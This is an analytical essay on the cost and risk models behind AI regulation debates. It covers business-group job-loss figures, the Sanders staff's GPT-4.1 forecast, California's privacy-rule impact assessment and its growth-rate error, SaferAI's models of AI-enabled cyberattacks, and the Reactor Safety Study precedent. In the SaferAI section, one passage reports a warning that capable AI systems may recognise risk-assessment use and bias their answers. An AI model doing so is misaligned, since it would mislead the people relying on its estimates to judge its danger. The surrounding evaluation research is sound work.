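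The Chamber's smaller figure, 92,000 jobs, rests on a claim that Colorado's rules, if applied nationwide, could slow small businesses' investment in AI by 0.17%. Crenshaw and Richards say they drew on the Common Sense Institute's method, in which the corresponding figure is 17%. They don't explain why theirs is a hundred times smaller. It may be a different quantity, or someone may have written the fraction 0.17 as 0.17%.

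### Ninety-seven million jobs, according to ChatGPT

Opponents of preemption had their own risk model, a forecast of job losses. Senator Bernie Sanders, the senior minority member of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, asked his staff to study how AI would affect workers. The minority staff's report, *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), forecast that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. It also criticised President Trump for trying to stop states from regulating AI and argued for policies Sanders favours, including a robot tax and a 32-hour week.

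The staff took 15,638 tasks across 774 occupations from a federal database that breaks occupations into tasks. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model to rate each task as impossible to automate within ten years, automatable with a human in the loop, partly automatable, or fully automatable. They counted core tasks double, combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced, and multiplied that by the number of people in the occupation in 2023. The estimates add up to 97 million displaced workers, including 89% of fast-food workers, 47% of truck drivers and 40% of registered nurses.

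Most of the result comes from how the staff convert scores into lost jobs, a step they do not explain. They treat an occupation whose tasks are 47% automatable as one that loses 47% of its workers. The model leaves out the cost of adopting the technology, any fall in prices that might bring in more customers, and any new jobs, although the staff argue that AI could take those too. If a tenth of the estimated displacement happened, fewer than 10 million jobs would be lost. Figures as exact as 3,310,372 lost fast-food jobs come from a chatbot's guesses about the 2030s, and the staff report no comparison with human raters.

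The staff were more open about this than the business groups were about their models. They wrote that "no one knows exactly what will happen", that the analysis "reflects all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT", and that it describes one possible future in which companies push automation aggressively. These caveats appear on the second page, but the subtitle gives only the 100 million figure.

Economists have a general objection to this kind of forecast. Rinehart (2025), in *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that a firm adopting new technology is "almost never replacing an entire job". Truck drivers also load and secure cargo, check paperwork and talk to dispatchers, so automating some of these tasks changes the job without necessarily ending it. Rinehart works at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and supports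 preemption. The labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards has different politics but similar doubts. She told Platformer, in *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, that she doesn't expect AI to create a permanently idle class, though she still wants a stronger safety net. Neither Rinehart nor Edwards was responding to the Sanders staff.

There is some evidence that AI has displaced workers. Rinehart cites research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers rose by 6% to 9%. This decline is far smaller than the forecast loss of 97 million jobs in ten years, but it would be a sensible starting point for a model.

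The staff built on the same study by Eloundou and colleagues that Young and colleagues used for their 10%. The study measured how many tasks language models might affect, but the staff used it as evidence of mass unemployment, and Young and colleagues used it as evidence of compliance costs.

### The case for counting the cost

Many compliance costs are fixed. A company has to read the law, document its system and set up an appeals process whether it has ten customers or ten million, so the cost per customer is highest for small firms. Differences between state laws add to these costs. The Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* argues that a company facing different state rules must either build the strictest version into every product or sell different versions in different states.

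Experience with the GDPR also suggests that compliance budgets understate the harm, because they leave out products that are never built. Besides the fall in venture capital, Young and colleagues cite research that found app developers left the market after the law took effect and the number of new apps fell by half. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes this kind of opportunity cost its main argument for restraint by states. But the GDPR covers nearly every business that handles personal data, while Colorado's law covers AI in certain decisions. A company can also leave Colorado for Utah, so another state gains part of what Colorado loses. That part of the loss would not occur if the same rule applied to all fifty states, which is the case the Chamber modelled.

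Official estimates can also be too low. Rinehart recounts that Colorado's analysts at first expected the state government to absorb the cost of SB 24-205 within existing budgets. By 2025 the state's budget director was estimating $2.5 million to $5 million a year. The difference again came from assumptions about the law's scope. Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 26-189* (2026) explains that the legislature's analysts had assumed the law would not apply to the state's existing computer systems, but software companies then added generative AI to ordinary office products.

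In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) called the economic impact of AI laws "largely unexplored". Instead of assuming percentages, he had language models read a bill, act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours needed. For New York's RAISE Act, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, this gave 1,070 to 2,810 hours per company in the first year. The method has the same weakness as asking GPT-4.1 about jobs, but a company could check the estimated hours against its own time sheets, though not an assumed 1% loss of productivity.

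Three kinds of data would help most: how many systems covered by the law a typical business has, how many hours the first companies to comply spent, and whether businesses in states with strict laws adopt AI more slowly than similar businesses elsewhere. The Census Bureau already collects much of the data for the last comparison. It surveys about 1.2 million businesses on a rotating basis and publishes AI use by state and industry. Rinehart reports that the share of businesses using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.9% in September 2025. Wagener warned that adoption would eventually slow "to a crawl". It was not doing so over this period, though it might have grown faster without state laws.

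### What became of preemption and of Colorado's law

Congress left preemption out of the defence bill. In December 2025 the White House set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and in 2026 members of Congress tried to combine preemption with federal safety rules.

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reported. The bill would require large developers to disclose and address catastrophic risks. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer advocates opposed it. A safety group told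 Roll Call (2026) that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

None of the business groups' models covers this proposal. Even on Wagener's assumptions, three years of preemption starting in 2027 would bring in $79 billion, not $561 billion. Because Colorado's law deals largely with businesses that use AI, a bar on laws about developing models might leave much of it in place, including the duties behind the forecast of 40,000 lost jobs.

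Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September 2026, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws. Bullis (2026) found dozens of AI bills in the House and Senate that month, including this one.

In modelling Colorado's law, Young and colleagues assumed that it would take effect in February 2026. The legislature postponed it to June 2026 in a special session in August 2025, the month their study came out. On 27 April 2026 a federal court ordered the state's attorney general not to enforce the law, or any amended version, until he had finished writing rules and the court had ruled in a case involving xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

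A week later the legislature's analysts published their assessment of SB 26-189, a bill to repeal the law and replace it with a lighter one from January 2027. Businesses would have to tell people before AI materially influences an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable outcome within 30 days, and offer a human review. Until 2030, most companies accused of breaking the rules would have 60 days to fix the problem. Lenders and schools that already follow federal notice rules would count as compliant, as would some insurers that follow existing state rules. The bill doesn't cover decisions about legal services, one of the six industries in the 40,000-job estimate. The analysts expected the bill to cost the state $120,596 in its first year, mostly to pay a lawyer to write the rules.

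## California's official impact assessment and the business lobby's reply

Trade groups, think tanks and a senator's staff built the American models described so far. In California, a regulator had to build one. State law requires an agency that proposes a rule with an economic impact above $50 million in a year, counting costs and benefits together, to publish a Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment covering costs, benefits, jobs and investment. The state's Department of Finance then reviews the assessment, and the department's comments go into the public file.

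The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which voters created in 2020 to enforce the state's consumer privacy law, commissioned the assessment from the consultancy Berkeley Economic Advising and Research and two economists at California State University, Sacramento. The agency was an interested party because it had spent almost three years preparing the rules under assessment.

### What the rules required and what they would cost

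The draft rules had three main parts. Larger businesses that handle a lot of personal data would need an independent cybersecurity audit every year. A business would have to write a risk assessment before selling personal data, processing sensitive data or using personal data to train certain kinds of AI, and could not go ahead if the risks to privacy outweighed the benefits. The third part covered software used to decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, or to profile people extensively, for example to target advertisements. Businesses would have to tell people about the software beforehand, explain its role on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out.

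In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) counted 52,326 businesses covered by the privacy law and estimated their direct costs at $3.5 billion in the first year. Audits accounted for about $2 billion, the automated-decision rules for $835 million, updates to older privacy rules for $369 million and risk assessments for $207 million.

Behnke and colleagues reached the $835 million figure by assuming 240 to 360 hours of programming per business, or about $27,000. They did not know how many businesses used automated decisions, so they calculated the total if 25%, 50% or 100% did and averaged the three results.

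### The benefits as a risk model

The model includes no benefit from the automated-decision rules. Behnke and colleagues found no data for valuing less discrimination or more control over personal data, so they described those benefits in words. All of the quantified benefit comes from cybercrime that the audits and risk assessments would prevent.

California's impact assessment started with the losses that Californians reported to the FBI from seven kinds of cybercrime between 2016 and 2023, calculated how fast each had grown, and projected the growth to 2036. To account for unreported crimes, it multiplied all the losses by five, because the FBI had found that only about 20% of the victims of one ransomware group, Hive, contacted law enforcement. It then assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the total.

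| | 2027 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported losses without the rules | $2.4 billion | $105.2 billion |
| Including unreported losses (× 5) | $12 billion | $526 billion |
| Losses prevented (12.6%) | $1.5 billion | $66.3 billion |

The California Department of Finance (2024) summarised the estimated benefits as $1.5 billion in the first year and an average of $18.6 billion a year over ten years. The total is $186 billion, against costs of $9.7 billion. More than a third of the benefit falls in the final year.

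The 12.6% comes from an IBM survey of organisations that had suffered data breaches, which found that breaches cost 12.6% more than average at organisations badly out of compliance with security rules. This is weak evidence for the effect of California's rules. The survey measured the cost of each breach, so it can't show that audits make breaches rarer. It also covered data breaches, whereas the published totals imply that most of the losses reported so far came from business email compromise, in which a fraudster hijacks or imitates a business email account to get someone to transfer money. And it measured the cost of breaking existing rules, whereas Behnke and colleagues based their cost estimates on the assumption that every business already obeyed existing law.

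None of this seems to matter much on the official figures. The baseline losses in those figures are so large that the rules would pay for themselves over ten years if they prevented just 0.7% of them.

### The error in the baseline

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), the state's largest business lobby, asked Capitol Matrix Consulting to review the assessment. *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* (Genest and Williams, 2024) found a mistake in the growth rates.

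Reported losses from business email compromise rose 358% between 2016 and 2023, to about 4.6 times their 2016 level. Behnke and colleagues divided the 358% by eight years, got 44.8% a year, and then compounded it. At that rate, losses would have grown thirteenfold between 2016 and 2023. Compounding 24.3% a year over seven years gives the reported rise.

Genest and Williams are right about this, and anyone can derive most of their corrected rates from the official ones. The correction cuts reported losses in 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion. They then mistakenly put the prevented losses for that year at $6.7 billion, when their figures give $5.8 billion.

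They gave a corrected saving only for 2036. Recalculating all ten years from the published totals with the corrected rates reduces the benefit from $186 billion to about $26 billion, and the prevention share then matters a great deal.

| Share of losses prevented | Net benefit over ten years, official growth | Net benefit over ten years, corrected growth |
|---|---|---|
| 12.6% | $176 billion | $16 billion |
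| 5% | $64 billion | about zero |
| 2% | $20 billion | −$6 billion |
| 1% | $5 billion | −$8 billion |

### The rest of the critique

Genest and Williams also attacked the assumption that victims report only 20% of losses. Ransomware made up about 1% of reported losses in 2023, and the FBI's figure is the share of victims who report, which is weak evidence of how much money goes unreported. These are good objections, but some multiplier is surely justified. With corrected growth and 12.6% prevention, the rules break even if true losses are about 1.9 times reported losses.

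On prevention, they searched the assessment's 59 references and found only two studies relevant to whether measures like these reduce successful attacks. By their account, one did not measure the quality of audits and the other found no evidence that strong auditing led to fewer successful attacks. They wrote that both studies "contradict" the assessment, which is too strong for the first. Still, nobody has shown that either 12.6% or 5% is right.

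They added that businesses would not let losses climb past $500 billion a year, roughly the current output of California's professional and business services sector, without responding. Firms would spend more on security even without new rules, so part of the benefit would have happened anyway. Correcting the growth rates removes most of the implausibility from the loss projections.

The business lobby pointed out that the assessment's hourly rates left out health insurance, pensions and payroll taxes, which add 30% or more to wages. Including them would raise the first-year cost by about $1 billion. The lobby also wanted to count companies outside California that sell into the state. The CPPA later replied that the law requires an assessment of effects on California businesses, which it takes to mean firms with a physical presence there. That settles the legal point, but Californians would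 still lose something if outside sellers withdrew.

Genest and Williams's most important objection concerns continuing costs. If customers can opt out of an automated decision, the business needs staff to run a second process for those who do. Behnke and colleagues counted the cost of programming but not of staff, and Genest and Williams did not estimate staff costs either. They instead quoted a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would raise global GDP by 7%, and argued that losing even a small fraction of California's share would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. As in the national models, the size of that fraction is an open question.

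They concluded that a net loss was "much more likely", but their corrections do not produce one. With the growth rates corrected and every cost raised by 30%, the quantified benefits are still about twice the costs. A net loss would require a much lower prevention share or multiplier, or large costs that nobody has estimated.

They also missed an inconsistency that would have helped them. Behnke and colleagues assumed that all 52,326 businesses would have to do risk assessments when calculating benefits, but averaged the same three coverage assumptions as for automated decisions when calculating costs. Audits alone produce $734 million of the $1.5 billion first-year benefit, and risk assessments account for the rest at about a tenth of the cost of the audits.

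### What the Department of Finance accepted

The California Department of Finance wrote that it "generally concurs with the methodology" but listed exceptions. The assessment's percentages implied state revenues of roughly $2 trillion, several times the real figure. The projected ratio of the state's economic output to its tax revenue, normally about 16 to 1, rose to 46 to 1 by 2036. The assessment also projected that the regulations would raise investment across the state by nearly 36%. The department asked for an explanation of that increase and for job effects broken down by industry.

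Behnke and colleagues had entered their costs and benefits into a model of the whole Californian economy, and they attributed the later surge in investment mainly to savings from reduced cybercrime. The department had therefore noticed results that the inflated baseline helped produce, but it did not trace them to the growth rates, as the lobby's consultants did six weeks later.

### The half of the model that lobbyists quoted

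CalChamber's campaign page *California Privacy Protection Agency's Overreach Will Drive Up Costs & Stifle Innovation* warned of $14 billion in business costs over ten years, 126,000 lost jobs by 2030 and $2.8 billion in lost state revenue by 2028. It attributed all three figures to the agency's own study but did not mention any benefits, including the study's forecast of 241,000 additional jobs by 2036.

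The agency's total was $9.7 billion, not $14 billion. The mistake may have come from an official form, the CPPA's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary*, which lists first-year costs of $3.5 billion and "average annual ongoing costs" of $1.0 billion. The second figure is the average over all ten years, including the first, so adding ten years at $1.0 billion to the first-year cost counts the first year twice and gives $13.5 billion.

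It can be reasonable to accept an agency's cost estimate and reject its benefit estimate. A regulator that wants a rule has no motive to exaggerate the rule's cost, so its figure is a plausible minimum. This reasoning does not apply to the job losses, which come from the model of the whole economy. In that model, $3.5 billion of compliance costs causes a $31 billion fall in investment in the first year, and the Department of Finance had asked for an explanation of that effect. Anyone who distrusts the model's later gains has the same reason to distrust its early losses. When the rules passed, CalChamber (2025) called the economic analysis "paper-thin" and, in the same sentence, cited it as an admission that tens of thousands of Californians would lose their jobs.

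### Compliance hours according to chatbots

Rinehart tested the official estimates of hours using the method he had applied to New York's RAISE Act, this time having ChatGPT, Claude and Grok play the role of compliance officers.

| | Official hours | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 150–240 | 40–150 |
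| Automated decisions, first year | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |

He concluded that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs. That is true of Claude and Grok, but ChatGPT's first-year range for automated decisions is mostly below the official one. The three chatbots' estimates for that work ranged from 80 to 730 hours, and there were no records from real companies to show which was closest. The exercise therefore can't establish that the official hours are too low, but it suggests checking the yearly upkeep of risk assessments first, because all three chatbots put it above the official range.

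His dollar totals contain a separate error that makes them about nine times too high. Using the official hours and wages, he put the ten-year cost of the automated-decision rules at $18 billion to $28 billion. The agency's yearly figures, $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, add up to $2 billion to $3.1 billion. His totals match the result of entering the ten-year sum as the cost of each year and then discounting at 2%.

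### Narrower rules, lower costs and higher benefits

In April 2025 the CPPA's board told its staff to narrow the automated-decision rules. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that he was pleased, and the board's chair, Jennifer Urban, called the result "cut to the bone", as the National Law Review reported. The revised rules covered only software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in a significant decision. They no longer covered profiling for advertising or the use of personal data to train automated systems, and the agency deleted every reference to artificial intelligence. Risk assessments became shorter, and audits would phase in by 2030. The board adopted the rules in July 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026.

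The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025) lowered the estimated ten-year cost from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Some of the reduction reflects lighter duties, and some reflects a new baseline, because the agency decided that all businesses should already be using a recognised security framework and cut the audit hours to match. The estimated first-year cost of the automated-decision rules fell by 83%, to $143 million. The cost per business did not change, and the entire reduction came from the agency's new assumption that 10% of businesses would have to comply, which it based on its own "knowledge and expertise".

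The estimated benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, though the rules were weaker. The CPPA attributed this to the growing effect of audits once they were fully in place. But it had also moved the ten-year window from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, replacing a year worth $1.5 billion with one worth $111 billion. Extending the original projection to 2037 gives roughly $100 billion for that year, so the new window accounts for nearly all of the increase. The $111 billion also means that the agency had not corrected the growth rates, since the corrected benefit for 2037 would be about $7 billion.

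The final form, the CPPA's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, puts the cost of the adopted rules at $4.8 billion, a less stringent alternative at $7.8 billion, and a more stringent one at $19.6 billion. The less stringent alternative should not cost more than the adopted rules. The agency had apparently updated the figures for its own rules but left those for the alternatives as they were in 2024.

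The assessment seems to have had little influence on the decision to narrow the rules. The agency said it narrowed them to simplify compliance, while consumer advocates blamed industry pressure. Afterwards the agency's executive director, Tom Kemp, cited the lower cost, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Because the model gave the automated-decision rules a cost and no benefit, it could only make cuts to them look like an improvement. Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the new definition left many Californians unprotected, but the agency had never put a value on that protection, so losing it did not change the total.

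## SaferAI's models of AI-enabled cyberattack and the nuclear study behind them

California's privacy agency did not estimate the cost of harm from automated decisions, but SaferAI, the nonprofit that wants risk modelling at the centre of AI governance, has tried to do so for AI-enabled cyberattacks. In December 2025 its researchers published nine risk models with colleagues from organisations including Cisco, RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) offered the results as a starting point and advised against using the exact numbers for decisions. SaferAI's precedent is a 1975 study of nuclear reactors, which critics attacked for years before American regulators adopted its method.

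### From scenario to simulation

Murray and colleagues first worked with four cybersecurity experts to narrow the possible scenarios to nine, from an amateur sending phishing emails to a leading state stealing secrets. They kept only attacks in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. This makes sense for a warning system, but it means an average uplift across the nine would exaggerate AI's effect on cybercrime as a whole.

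SaferAI split the frequency term of its risk formula into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each makes in a year. With the chance of success and the damage per success, that gives four factors to estimate. It took the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods.

In the baseline, attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest task on the tests described below. Murray and colleagues built it from police reports, news coverage and security companies' surveys, much of it two or three years old. One expert reviewed each baseline, and they usually accepted the expert's proposed changes.

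The modellers then chose two benchmarks, or standard tests, as a measurable stand-in for AI's growing ability. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The modellers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts to estimate attackers' chance of passing a given step of an attack if they had an AI that could solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking. The answers link a benchmark score to a level of risk, so in principle anyone can enter a new AI system's score and get the expected damage.

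Human experts worked through only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of difficulty, giving written reasons for all fifty best guesses, and made all the estimates again after a workshop led by experienced forecasters. SaferAI approached 43 specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The whole exercise took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

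In the final Monte Carlo simulation, each run drew all its inputs from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high estimates stayed together.

### Ten gangs and $102 million

Murray and colleagues published the calculation behind the ransomware baseline. They assumed ten criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year, with a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success, for a total of $102 million a year.

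Four-fifths of the damage is the cost of recovery, which SaferAI puts at $650,000, based on a 2025 survey by Sophos. Sophos sells security software and so has a commercial interest in the subject. A year earlier it had reported $1.2 million to $1.5 million for companies of roughly this size, which would have raised the baseline to roughly $175 million to $215 million. Estimates of the average ransom vary even more. Across companies of all sizes, Sophos's figure is about four times that of Coveware, a firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, and three-quarters of that of CrowdStrike, another security company.

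The modellers also checked their baseline against an outside total. Their ten groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling that up to their estimate of the whole ransomware business gives $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, counted worldwide in 2024. The check covers only ransoms, which are about a fifth of the damage, but few of the models used in debates over AI law have been checked even this much.

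### The results

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than in the baseline, with the largest rise in the amateur phishing scenario. Across the scenarios, damage rose further with a hypothetical AI that could solve both benchmarks. None of the four factors drove the increase in every scenario, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. Murray and colleagues also modelled some attacks twice, with small and large victims, to see whether AI lets criminals move up to bigger targets. They found no clear sign of this for ransomware and mixed evidence for attacks on infrastructure.

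The ranges are very wide. These are the estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies, with the most likely value first and the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets:

| | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Damage per year | $103 million ($9 million–$1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million–$2.9 billion) |

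In the first column, the top of the range for damage is about 200 times the bottom. Someone who wanted to play down the danger could also wrongly claim that AI adds nothing by comparing the $103 million with the $102 million baseline. The baseline is the product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is well above it. Murray and colleagues correctly compared the two averages.

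In two of SaferAI's scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states, expected damage fell when attackers got the AI of late 2025. Part of the stated reason is that today's AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. The rest is a misleading artefact of SaferAI's method. The estimates for the AI case often had narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the best guess stays the same. Under SaferAI's averaging rule, a best guess of $1 million with a range of $0.5 million to $10 million gives an average of $2.4 million, but narrowing the range to $0.5 million to $1.5 million reduces the average to $1 million.

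### Five simulated experts

The table above comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, not from the nine human experts. The modellers prompted it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. These simulated experts also supplied the uplift estimates for the other eight scenarios, and one human specialist checked the estimates for implausible values.

The ransomware scenario was the only one that both groups estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors that the model multiplies together are quantities, so these gaps compound. If all three were 70% lower, the total would be about one thirty-seventh of the human figure. The humans' estimate of the increase in risk was larger than the simulated experts',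 in places by more than a factor of ten. If the humans are right, the published results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

Nobody knows whether the human estimates are accurate. One of the nine participants gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline, apparently because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which proposes a framework for testing simulated panels, cites earlier work in which language models' ratings of scenarios agreed only moderately with people's.

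There is also a circularity, because Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on Cybench to define the best AI of late 2025, so the same system was estimating how dangerous an AI with its own abilities would be. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns in general terms that more capable systems may recognise when someone is using them for risk assessment, and that their answers could then become biased. It reports on a workshop of 22 experts, and several of its authors work at SaferAI.

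### The Code of Practice and the "advocacy tool"

These models could matter in law because of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they are complying with the AI Act. The Code covers four dangers: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 3.3, the companies with the most advanced models should work out how each danger could cause harm. Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that experts have not agreed on what the state of the art is.

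Jan and Charbel (2025) argued on the internet forum LessWrong that if outsiders publish better risk models, the Code will "in theory" require companies to use them. They said the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules, should then block the AI models of companies that don't comply. They judged the Code's other demands, such as testing AI systems and adding safeguards, to be either well covered already or harder for outsiders to influence. They also listed "advocacy tool" among the uses of risk modelling, giving the example of a campaigner who could state that releasing a certain AI model would kill 10,000 people in expectation through engineered pandemics.

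They conceded that experts and professional forecasters differ by a factor of a hundred in their estimates of some of these risks, and that published models could give bad actors ideas. Still, if someone builds a model to make a particular statement possible, its parameters need unusually careful checking.

The law also constrains companies less than they suggest. A duty to use state-of-the-art methods doesn't oblige a company to accept an outsider's parameters. A developer could adopt SaferAI's full structure, put in its own lower estimates of uplift, and get a low estimate of risk. While experts disagree about the method, it could also choose a different structure. The AI Office might still find the public models useful for asking a company why its figure for a given step is so much lower.

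Legal limits and model outputs don't always use the same measure either. Jackson and colleagues note that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk by events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. SaferAI's models estimate average damage per year. Two thousand ransomware attacks a year at $1 million each would cause $2 billion in annual damage, but none would be a catastrophe under that definition. Murray and colleagues concede that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding a given loss.

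SaferAI says it has begun working with the European Commission and government AI safety institutes to help other organisations build risk models. The Commission is also buying expertise elsewhere. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the consultancy Capgemini was preparing to lead the consortium, whose work could lead to compulsory audits before the most capable models go on sale.

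### Why not just ask for the total?

In a public exchange, the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger asked SaferAI's researchers whether it would be better to show experts a new AI system, along with everything known about it, and ask how much damage it would probably do in a year. He suspected this would give better answers than multiplying the number of attackers by the attempts each makes, their chance of success and the damage from each successful attack. He also thought benchmark scores were a poor guide to what a system such as Anthropic's Mythos Preview might do.

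His main reason was that the multiplication leaves out considerations that could each greatly change the answer. If attacks become very profitable, many more people will attempt them. If victims lose too much money, they will spend more on defence. Companies can use AI to find flaws in their own software before criminals do, governments may step in if losses soar, and AI may make entirely new kinds of attack possible. An expert who estimates the total directly can take all of this into account, at least roughly, but the formula is limited to terms fixed in advance.

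SaferAI's researchers replied that the experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and agree on. They cited *Uncertain Judgements*, a standard textbook on expert elicitation, for evidence that breaking a question down improves the answers, but admitted that the underlying studies are old and may not apply to their case. Their best argument was that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it can't help a defender decide which step to block or a critic find which number to dispute.

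Roger thought that easy agreement was a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. He argued that if experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the model combines the steps. Leaving the combination to the modellers hides that disagreement, and most of the experts might reject the modellers' method. The researchers answered that experts asked for a total may each have a different scenario in mind, so some of their disagreement is about what the question means. Narrow questions at least separate this from disagreement about the risk itself.

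Both points are sound, and an experiment could show which matters more. The modellers could ask the same experts to estimate both the individual steps and the total, then publish both sets of estimates. A large gap between them would show how much the formula misses. SaferAI's researchers said they would like to do this but lacked the time and the money to pay experts. This reason is somewhat unconvincing, since each of the nine experts had already made fifty estimates twice, and one more question would have added little work.

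*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* is close to the kind of study Roger had in mind. It surveyed a small group about annual losses from worms, programs that spread by themselves from one computer to another. The median estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars, if AI that could help make worms became widely available. The respondents disagreed about what AI companies should do in response. The estimate also has no parameters that a reader who doubts the total could change.

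### Correlation, defenders and coverage

SaferAI's researchers conceded to Roger that their formula treats its parameters as independent. This understates the average risk if the factors tend to rise and fall together. Suppose each of the four factors is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so that its average is 2. If the factors vary independently, the average risk is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If they are all high or all low together, it is the average of 1 and 81, or 41. Murray and colleagues account for part of this dependence by tying every factor to a benchmark score and drawing each run's estimates from a single expert.

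Jackson and colleagues explain why modellers seldom go further. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be linked, and a model with ten parameters has forty-five. Every link needs another estimate from experts who already struggle with the simpler ones. SaferAI's researchers gave Roger much the same defence, saying that including badly estimated links might do more harm than leaving links out.

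They said the biggest drawback of their models for now is probably that the models are static, with defenders carrying on as before while attackers get better AI. Murray and colleagues justify this by saying they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also sets defenders' gains from AI to zero. AI developers have an obvious reason to object, and the Frontier Model Forum, the association of leading AI companies, argues in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that firms must weigh the benefits to defenders too. The forum is right, whatever its motives, because someone deciding whether to release an AI system needs to know the net effect.

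Nine scenarios also cover only part of the danger. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop concluded that many current methods give something like a lower bound on risk. That is good enough for comparing two safeguards, but deciding that a system is safe to release requires a worst-case estimate. SaferAI would like regulators to use risk models for that decision. Touzet and colleagues propose that developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance.

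The total may not even be a lower bound. Missing scenarios make it too low, but missing defences make the estimate for each scenario too high, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. Jackson and colleagues recommend running several models with different structures and checking whether they rank safeguards in the same order, even if their dollar figures differ.

### The Reactor Safety Study

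SaferAI answers doubts about its first numbers by pointing to the history of nuclear power. American regulators originally argued that the worst credible accident would harm nobody, because physical barriers would contain the radiation. In 1966 experts recognised that a melting core in a large reactor could break through those barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely, but they had no estimate of its probability.

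The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, ordered a study in 1972. Congress wanted one before it debated renewing the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. So the first large risk model of this kind came from an interested party, for use in a political decision. One of the commission's advisers asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

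Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed the work. His team studied two power plants, Surry in Virginia and Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. They started from an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and mapped what could happen next, depending on which safety systems worked. They then traced each system's possible failure back to the pumps, valves and human mistakes that could cause it. The newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the result in October 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, known by its document number, WASH-1400. It estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

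Rasmussen's team had the same difficulty with correlation that SaferAI has. Two pumps that each fail once in a thousand tries will both fail once in a million if their failures are unrelated, and once in a thousand if they always fail together. When the team couldn't tell how closely failures were related, it compromised by taking the geometric mean of the two extremes, which in this example is about 1 in 30,000, though it had no data to support that choice.

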